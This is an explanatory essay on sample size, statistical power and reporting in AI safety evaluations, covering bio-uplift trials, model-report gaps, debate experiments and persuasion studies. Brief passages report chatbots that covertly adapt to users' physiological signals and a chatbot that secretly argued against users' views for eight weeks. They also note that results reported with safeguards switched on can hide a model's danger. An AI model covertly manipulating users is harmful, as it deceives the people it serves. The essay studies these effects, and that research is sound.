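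Companies can also conceal results deliberately. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. It also describes a subtler problem in AI, where developers report results only for models with safeguards switched on. Such a model may look much less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed the safeguards.

### Trials that take longer than a release

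Commercial schedules affect which evidence exists. Righetti, who helped run the trial with 153 novices, writes in his post for METR that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. The trial took eight weeks, after more than a year of full-time work by a team of four. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. A company that decides on that timescale can use a benchmark or a quick study of a few people but can't wait for a trial like this one.

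The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant (calculated from the published figures). Righetti considers this affordable because it is in the same range as two leading biology benchmarks, which cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials well. He may be right, but he is recruiting for the organisation that ran the trial, which may influence his view.

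He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how well those benchmarks predict what people can do. He says it is easy to give participants another model because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if everyone can use all the models, but then the trial can't show which one helped. To compare two models with each other and with the internet alone, researchers would have to divide 153 people into three groups of 51, leaving even less statistical power than the original trial had.

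Righetti also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them can take months. Having safeguards ready could improve the research too, because an unwelcome result would be less likely to delay a release and the company would have less reason to explain it away.

### What model reports leave out

Most outsiders learn about a company's safety tests from the report that accompanies a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of these reports with the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025.

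Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one of the three reports, and seven were met by none. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

Some omissions could change a reader's conclusion. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. On one of those tests, though, the experts had answered a harder version.

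The version of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one right answer. SecureBio, the test's developer, used a harder version with several right answers per question, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have seen no progress between the two models on this test. OpenAI's use of the easier version is no sign of concealment, because SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder one only after OpenAI's report came out.

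None of the reports clearly stated what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. Without such a statement, a company can decide what its results mean after seeing them, as a researcher without a plan can.

The comparison is limited evidence against the companies. The reports came out before the standard existed, and the three people who graded them had helped write it, although they asked the companies to point out mistakes. The graders also looked only at benchmarks, so their scores don't show how fully companies report trials with human participants.

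More recent evidence on benchmarks suggests that outsiders seldom check companies' results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Repeating a human trial costs far more than rerunning a benchmark, so independent checks of human studies are presumably even rarer.

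### Are researchers hiding null results?

Unwelcome and unexpected results do get published, so suppression alone does not fully explain the public record. Parrish and colleagues said in the titles of two papers that debate had not helped, although its supporters had hoped it would. METR published a finding of a slowdown that contradicted nearly everyone's forecasts, and later told readers not to rely on its second trial. Anthropic reported that biologists wrote significantly better plans with Claude Mythos Preview, a result that a company trying to hide risks would be unlikely to publish.

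OpenAI's null result for GPT-4 is weaker evidence of openness, because it was reassuring about the company's own product. But OpenAI did disclose in a footnote that a different analysis would have given a statistically significant result, which gave critics such as Marcus the information they needed to challenge the finding.

However, we can't tell from published null results how many others remain unpublished. Large trials are hard to leave unpublished. Hong's trial, for example, had a public plan, and forecasters were waiting to find out whether they had been right. But a team that tries a new oversight method on ten colleagues and sees nothing interesting can move on without telling anyone. We should therefore expect publication bias to be worst among the smallest studies. The meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues are consistent with this, since smaller experiments reported larger gains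 from giving people AI.

Measuring how publication incentives affect which results are seen would require a list of alignment studies that includes unpublished ones. Researchers can compile such lists for medicines because regulators hold records of trials that never appeared in a journal. For alignment, ethics boards and recruitment companies would have some of the information, and AI companies would have to supply the rest, perhaps in confidence to an independent body. For each study, the list would need the planned sample size and main outcome, the result, and whether and when the team made it public. It should include pilots because they are the studies most likely to go unpublished.

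A survey could provide a rougher answer sooner. Bell and Kampman describe a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67% of whom admitted to selective reporting, and suggest doing the same in machine learning. A survey of alignment researchers could also cover how often they pre-register studies or try to repeat someone else's. For comparison, Bennett and colleagues found pre-registration in 10% of sports science papers, and cite rates of 43% in four leading psychology journals and 40% among randomised trials in economics.

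The list of studies could be short and still be useful. If it contained 40 null results and teams had published about half of them, the 95% interval for the publication rate would extend roughly 15 percentage points to either side. That is imprecise, but enough to tell whether alignment researchers publish nearly all their null results or leave many of them out.

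## When is a small study enough, and how can one be made more informative?

One clear case is enough to show that something can happen. If a judge who has read the whole story still accepts a false answer after a debate, then debate can fail even with a well-informed judge. This is the strongest argument for small studies, and it works best for finding flaws. The case must be unmistakable, and it supports only the claim that such a thing can happen.

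Claims about AI usually do go further. In the Los Alamos laboratory study, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that four of the five novices with ChatGPT completed the whole three-day procedure, given two attempts. This proves that a novice with a chatbot can do it. But three of the five novices with only the internet did it too, and experts had helped people in both groups when they got stuck. To show that AI makes something possible, researchers also need to know that people can't do it without AI, and a few failures by people without AI are weak evidence of that.

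### No failures among twenty people

Suppose 20 people try a new method of checking an AI system's advice, and none of them accepts a dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 5% when p is about 14%. The result is therefore compatible with a method that fails for about one person in seven.

| People tested, no failures | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
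|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

When none of n participants has had an event, 3/n closely approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate, provided n is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or even no complications.

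The calculation assumes that the 20 people are a random sample of future users. If the method fails only for a particular tenth of users, a random group of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. Asking each person fifty more questions would not lower that chance.

The 14% is an upper limit, and using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company compares this method with another that failed for 30 of 300 people. The second method's upper limit is about 13%, so if the company chooses the lower limit, it will pick the method known to fail 10% of the time. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the first method's expected rate is only about 4.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper limits this way and recommends starting from whatever outside evidence exists. Without such evidence, the expected rate depends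 on which "neutral" starting assumption the company picks, and another common one gives 2.4%.

### Measuring a few people well

A small study can be enough to detect a large effect, but researchers need a reason to expect a large effect other than the study's own result. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that secretly adapt to people's physiological signals, had 24 participants with four conversations each. In one comparison, the odds that a person moved towards the chatbot's position were 3.2 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. For someone who otherwise had an even chance of moving, that interval implies a chance between 60% and 87%, so the effect, if real, could be moderate or very large.

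Perception researchers have a better argument for small studies. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that vision studies often test two or three people, many of them members of the laboratory, and that the field shows no sign of a replication crisis. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself. Smith and Little admit that famous successes are a somewhat biased sample, because less successful studies tend to be forgotten. Their main argument is that each person in these experiments does hundreds or thousands of trials, enough to measure the effect in that person alone, so a study of six people is six replications.

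In one simulation, four participants each contributed 400 response times in each of four conditions. Testing each person separately detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A test on the group average did about as well only when all four had the effect. When one of them lacked it, the group test's power fell to about 30%, and its result would not have shown that three people had the effect and one did not.

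Testing a few people many times requires precise measurements, participants who differ little from one another, and a task they can repeat without earlier trials changing later ones. Vision researchers make these conditions easier to meet by using practised observers and adjusting the stimuli to each person's eyesight. Smith and Little accept that more people are needed when the aim is to estimate something about a population, when measuring a behaviour changes it, or when each person can supply only limited data.

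Debate experiments don't meet most of these conditions. Detecting a rise in one judge's accuracy from 74% to 84%, with 80% power, would take about 256 questions in each experimental condition, or more than 500 sessions. Khan's judges averaged about 45 sessions. After 500 sessions, a judge would also be very different from a new one.

If a study can test each person reliably, it can also estimate how common an effect is. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) count the people who individually show a significant effect and correct for false positives. If a share γ of the population has the effect and the false positive rate is α, the expected share of significant results is γ + (1 − γ)α. In one of their simulations, 10 of 20 people had a detectable effect, and the estimated share was 47%, with a 96% interval from 25% to 70%. So even when each person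 is measured well, a sample of 20 can leave it unclear whether a quarter of the population has the effect or most of it does.

Ince and colleagues also argue that a handful of people can provide strong evidence that an effect exists in at least one person. Three significant results among five people, for example, are stronger evidence than a group test on 50 people with a p-value of 0.008, because the chance of three or more false positives among five people is 0.0012. They say that two significant results are enough, but they mistakenly use the p-value for three. The correct value for two is about 0.023. The argument depends on having enough trials to test each person separately.

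### Describing instead of testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues defend small studies on different grounds. They concluded that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what people do with the AI system, including their mistakes at each step, and give an observer's notes as much weight as the success rate.

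With only five people in each group, a significance test would have been of little use. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one without it. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −16 to +73, and the gap would have had to be at least four people to be statistically significant (calculated from the published counts). The team found the intended protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

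The observations were more informative. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the voice distracting and mostly used text instead. The text-only model used in the main study seemed to solve the red-button problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A success rate would have shown none of this. The observations also suggest a possible safeguard, having models refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain equipment.

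The biostatistician Peter Bacchetti defends small early medical trials for a related reason in an interview with Ghose, *Q&A*. He argues that because most new treatments fail, large early trials waste time on bad ideas, and that insisting on them may stop some good ideas from being tried. *Are Underpowered Studies Ever Justified?* (Neuroskeptic, 2017) presents the opposing view of Rik Crutzen and Gjalt-Jorn Peters, who say that such studies often can't answer their research questions. These views can both be right, since informal early trials were enough to discover the red-button problem, but the ten people in the main study were too few to show whether ChatGPT raises a novice's chance of success.

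A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards needs to know how much the model helps, even if, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, regulators and designers don't currently need a single go/no-go answer from these studies. The company can't learn from a rich description whether the gain is two points or forty, so a study that gives up significance tests still needs to report an estimate and an interval. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends relying less on yes-or-no verdicts of significance, and reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals instead. The interval from −16 to +73 points is useful because it shows a company that it still knows almost nothing about the size of the effect.

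Some of the descriptive findings are also causal claims. For example, a study would have to compare long answers with short ones to show that long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule for choosing a sample size. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest testing at least 100 people with AI, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance would require a group of 299. They add that a larger study is better, all else being equal. Their preferred long-term plan is to run a few large trials, find out exactly where AI helps, and build tests of those steps that researchers can repeat cheaply on each new model. Small descriptive studies fit well at the start of that plan.

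### More people, more questions or both conditions?

A team with a fixed budget can often learn more by changing the design. Testing each person with and without the method is usually the largest improvement, because it removes differences in skill between people from the comparison. But the first condition may affect the second. A novice who has learned from a chatbot how to grow bacteria will still know it when working with only the internet. A judge who has already seen a question can't judge it afresh, so the team needs different questions for the two conditions and should assign them at random. Everyone also has to work without AI for part of the time, which drove developers and tasks away from METR's second trial.

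The choice between more people and more questions depends on their relative costs. Let C be the cost of recruiting and training one person, c the cost of one judgment, τ the standard deviation of the gain across people and σ² the variance of a single judgment. Minimising the variance formula for repeated testing on a fixed budget gives the best number of judgments per person in each condition:

m = (σ/τ) × √(C/c).

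If σ² is 0.2, τ is 10 percentage points, and training a judge costs as much as 20 judgments, the best number of judgments per judge is 20 in each condition. If recruiting a judge costs no more than one judgment, as is nearly the case on some online platforms, the best number is four or five, and the rest of the money should go toward recruiting more judges.

Splitting a long task into independent parts can also help, and takes little extra work. In the Los Alamos study, only one person without AI reached the third day on the first attempt, so the study provided almost no evidence about whether AI helps with that day's work. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend letting everyone attempt every part, even if they failed the previous one. The researchers then learn less about how errors build up over a whole procedure, unless they also record who could have finished it without being allowed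 to continue after a failure.

Sample quality can matter more than any of these choices. *When small data beats big data* (2018) argues that a good small sample can support better conclusions than a bad large one. If a survey's method makes its estimate wrong by six percentage points, a million responses won't fix it, and a random sample of about 70 people would typically be no further off. A sample of 70 volunteers from the researchers' own university has both the random error of a small sample and the bias of a poorly chosen one.

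### A simulation plan for 20 judges

The formulas so far assume simple designs. For more complicated ones, researchers can simulate data, analyse it as they plan to analyse the real data, and see how often they get the right answer. Suppose a team has 20 judges and wants to compare debate with consultancy on 40 questions. An AI system has written a debate and a consultancy for each question. Each judge sees every question once, 20 as debates and 20 as consultancies, and each question appears as a debate for ten judges and as a consultancy for the other ten.

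1. The team decides what gain it needs to detect. Here it is ten percentage points, from 60% with consultancy to 70% with debate, which are roughly the figures in Rahman's experiment.

2. It writes down how a judgment comes about. The log odds that judge j is right about question k are

 0.44 + aⱼ + qₖ + x(0.56 + bⱼ + dₖ),

 where x is 1 for a debate and 0 for a consultancy. The judge's skill a has a standard deviation of 0.4, and the question's easiness q has one of 0.6. The extra gains b and d, for particular judges and questions, each have a standard deviation of 0.55, or about ten percentage points. All of these are guesses. The team chose 0.44 and 0.56 so that accuracy averages 60% and 70% over all judges and questions.

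3. The program draws a value for each judge and question and produces 800 judgments. Suppose it gives a judge a skill of +0.3, a question an easiness of −0.5, and the extra gains −0.2 and +0.1. The judge's chance of being right about this question is 56% after a consultancy and 67% after a debate. The program then draws a random number to decide whether the judge was right.

4. The team fits the mixed model it intends to use on the real data, with random slopes for both judges and questions, and records the estimate and whether it is significant.

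5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 a thousand times. The share of significant results is the power, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

6. The team sets the average gain to zero and runs everything again. About 5% of results should now be significant. A test that treated all 800 judgments as independent would give about 10%.

7. It changes the guesses and the design to see which of them matter.

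The variance formula for judges and questions predicts roughly what the program should find, which is a useful check for mistakes in the code.

| Judges | Questions | True average gain | Spread of gains across judges | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 10 points | 10 points | 4.2 points | 63% |
| 20 | 40 | 10 points | 15 points | 4.8 points | 50% |
| 20 | 40 | 5 points | 10 points | 4.2 points | 21% |
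| 20 | 80 | 10 points | 10 points | 3.3 points | 81% |
| 40 | 40 | 10 points | 10 points | 3.1 points | 87% |

With the first design, an estimate would have to reach about nine points to be significant, so significant results would exaggerate a ten-point gain by a factor of only about 1.3. But the team would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing that gain, and would probably miss a gain of five points. Doubling the questions would help nearly as much as doubling the judges, without the need to train 20 more people. At 15 minutes a session, the extra questions would add 200 hours of judging.

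The weakest part of the plan is its guess about how much gains vary across judges, because nobody knows the true spread and a small pilot can't measure it well. The team should therefore choose a design that still works under a fairly pessimistic guess. It could also publish the program as its pre-registration, since the code already specifies the main outcome, the model and the number of judges. If the pre-registered analysis turns out to suit the real data badly, the team can still run a better one, as long as it reports both and says which came first.

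### Looking early and sharing the work

A team may want to stop a study early if the first results are clear, but each extra test of the data raises the false positive rate. One common plan keeps the rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end. In the example, the team could stop after ten judges only if the estimated gain were at least 16 points. If the true gain is ten points, every trial that stops early will overstate it by more than half. Planned early tests are most useful when a trial is large or when continuing could harm people. In a study of 20 judges, they mostly let the team stop with an exaggerated estimate.

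A hierarchical Bayesian model can make better use of the data from each person. In the example, each judge's own gain has a standard error of about 14 points, so a judge who appears to gain 30 points has probably been lucky. If the group average is 10 points and true gains vary by 10, the model would estimate this judge's gain at about 17. This is a large improvement if the team wants to know which judges benefit. Smith and Little warn that such models need correct assumptions about the population as well as about each person, and that they pull people towards the average even when those people really are unusual. With 20 judges, the team can't check those assumptions well, so it should report how much its answer changes under different assumptions.

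Several laboratories could also run the same protocol. If five teams each tested 20 judges on the same 40 questions, the standard error would fall from 4.2 to about 2.3 points, and the power to detect a five-point gain would rise from 21% to about 56%. If each team wrote its own 40 questions, power would rise to about 76%, because the combined study would sample 200 questions instead of 40. These figures assume that results don't depend on which laboratory runs the study, which the project could check. The main difficulty is coordination. All five teams have to agree on the details, use the same AI model before its owner withdraws it, and wait for the slowest team. They also have to commit to publishing everything, since pooling only the successful teams' results would exaggerate the effect again.

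### Can language models stand in for people?

Model ratings cost almost nothing, so researchers can use them to replace human ratings or to supplement them. Prediction-powered inference combines thousands of model ratings with a few human ones without assuming that the model is right. The model rates every item, people rate a random subset, and comparing the two sets of ratings on that subset shows how far the model's ratings tend to be off.

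If a model rates N items, and people rate n others that the model also rates, the simplest version is

estimate = (average model rating of the N items) + (average of human minus model rating on the n items).

Suppose a model approves 80% of 1,000 chatbot answers. On 50 more answers, people approve 62% and the model approves 76%, so the model's approval rate is 14 points too high. The corrected estimate of the human approval rate is 80 − 14 = 66%.

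The correction removes the model's bias, but the precision of the corrected estimate depends on the 50 human ratings. Suppose the model and the people disagree on 11 of those 50 answers. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 6.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for the human ratings alone, so a thousand model ratings add almost no precision. The raw model ratings would give 80% with a standard error of only 1.3 points, but that estimate would be wrong by many standard errors.

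A refined version multiplies the model's ratings by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula, so that a poor model counts for less. With the best weight and many model ratings, the variance of the estimate is about (1 − ρ²) times what it would be with the human ratings alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and model ratings. In the example, ρ² is about 0.28, and the standard error falls to 5.9 points. For 50 human ratings to give as precise an estimate as 100 would alone, ρ² would have to be 0.5. Arawjo suggests that the method is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and that a model is too poor to use when ρ² is below 0.2.

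Arawjo's software also does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human ratings, because the estimate of the model's bias is then too unstable. The human-rated items need to be a random sample of all the items, or the correction may not apply to the others. If one person supplies all the human ratings, the method corrects the model towards that person's taste. Adding more model ratings does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few people.

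Researchers often skip the correction after showing that the model agrees well with people, but Arawjo's simulations suggest that this is a mistake. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a model can agree with people on nearly every item and still slightly favour one of two conditions, such as the one with longer answers. When the ratings contain little random noise, even a slight bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

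Using models to replace participants is a bigger step than using them to rate pieces of work, because the question is often how people react. Carro's weaker AI judges, for example, didn't respond to debates the way people did. A team could in principle use a smaller number of real judges to correct the results from simulated ones, but it would need real judges in both conditions, and the simulated judges would help only if they tended to be right and wrong on the same questions as people.

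### What several thousand people can show

Some experiments on people and AI are now far larger than anything in the debate research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four pre-registered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In these experiments, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. A sample this large gives a very precise estimate of the average effect on listeners, but how well the results generalize to other champion debaters also depends on how many champions took part.

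Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) show in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that a trial can be both large and long. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 points.

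A small study could not have found this. With 20 people per group, a measured effect has to be more than 0.6 standard deviations to be significant, so the study would probably have missed even the effect of the open conversation. Any significant result for the covert chatbot would have been at least 18 times too large. A medium-sized study might have misled people more. With about 120 people per group, a team that tested only the open conversation could have detected its effect and concluded that chatbots are a serious threat to elections. Velez and colleagues argue that most earlier evidence has this problem, because it comes from surveys that assign people to conversations they might never choose to have.

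Even a trial with 3,160 people can't measure an effect of 0.034 precisely. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would reduce the standard error, perhaps by a lot. Without adjustment, reliably detecting an effect this small would take more than 13,000 people per group. The trial is therefore better evidence that eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect than that it had any. Safety decisions often require ruling out a large effect, which is what small studies do worst.

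Both projects studied ordinary people talking to a chatbot, which needs no laboratory, training or rare skill. Hong's laboratory trial cost $12,400 per participant, so a study of 3,160 novices at that rate would cost about $39 million.
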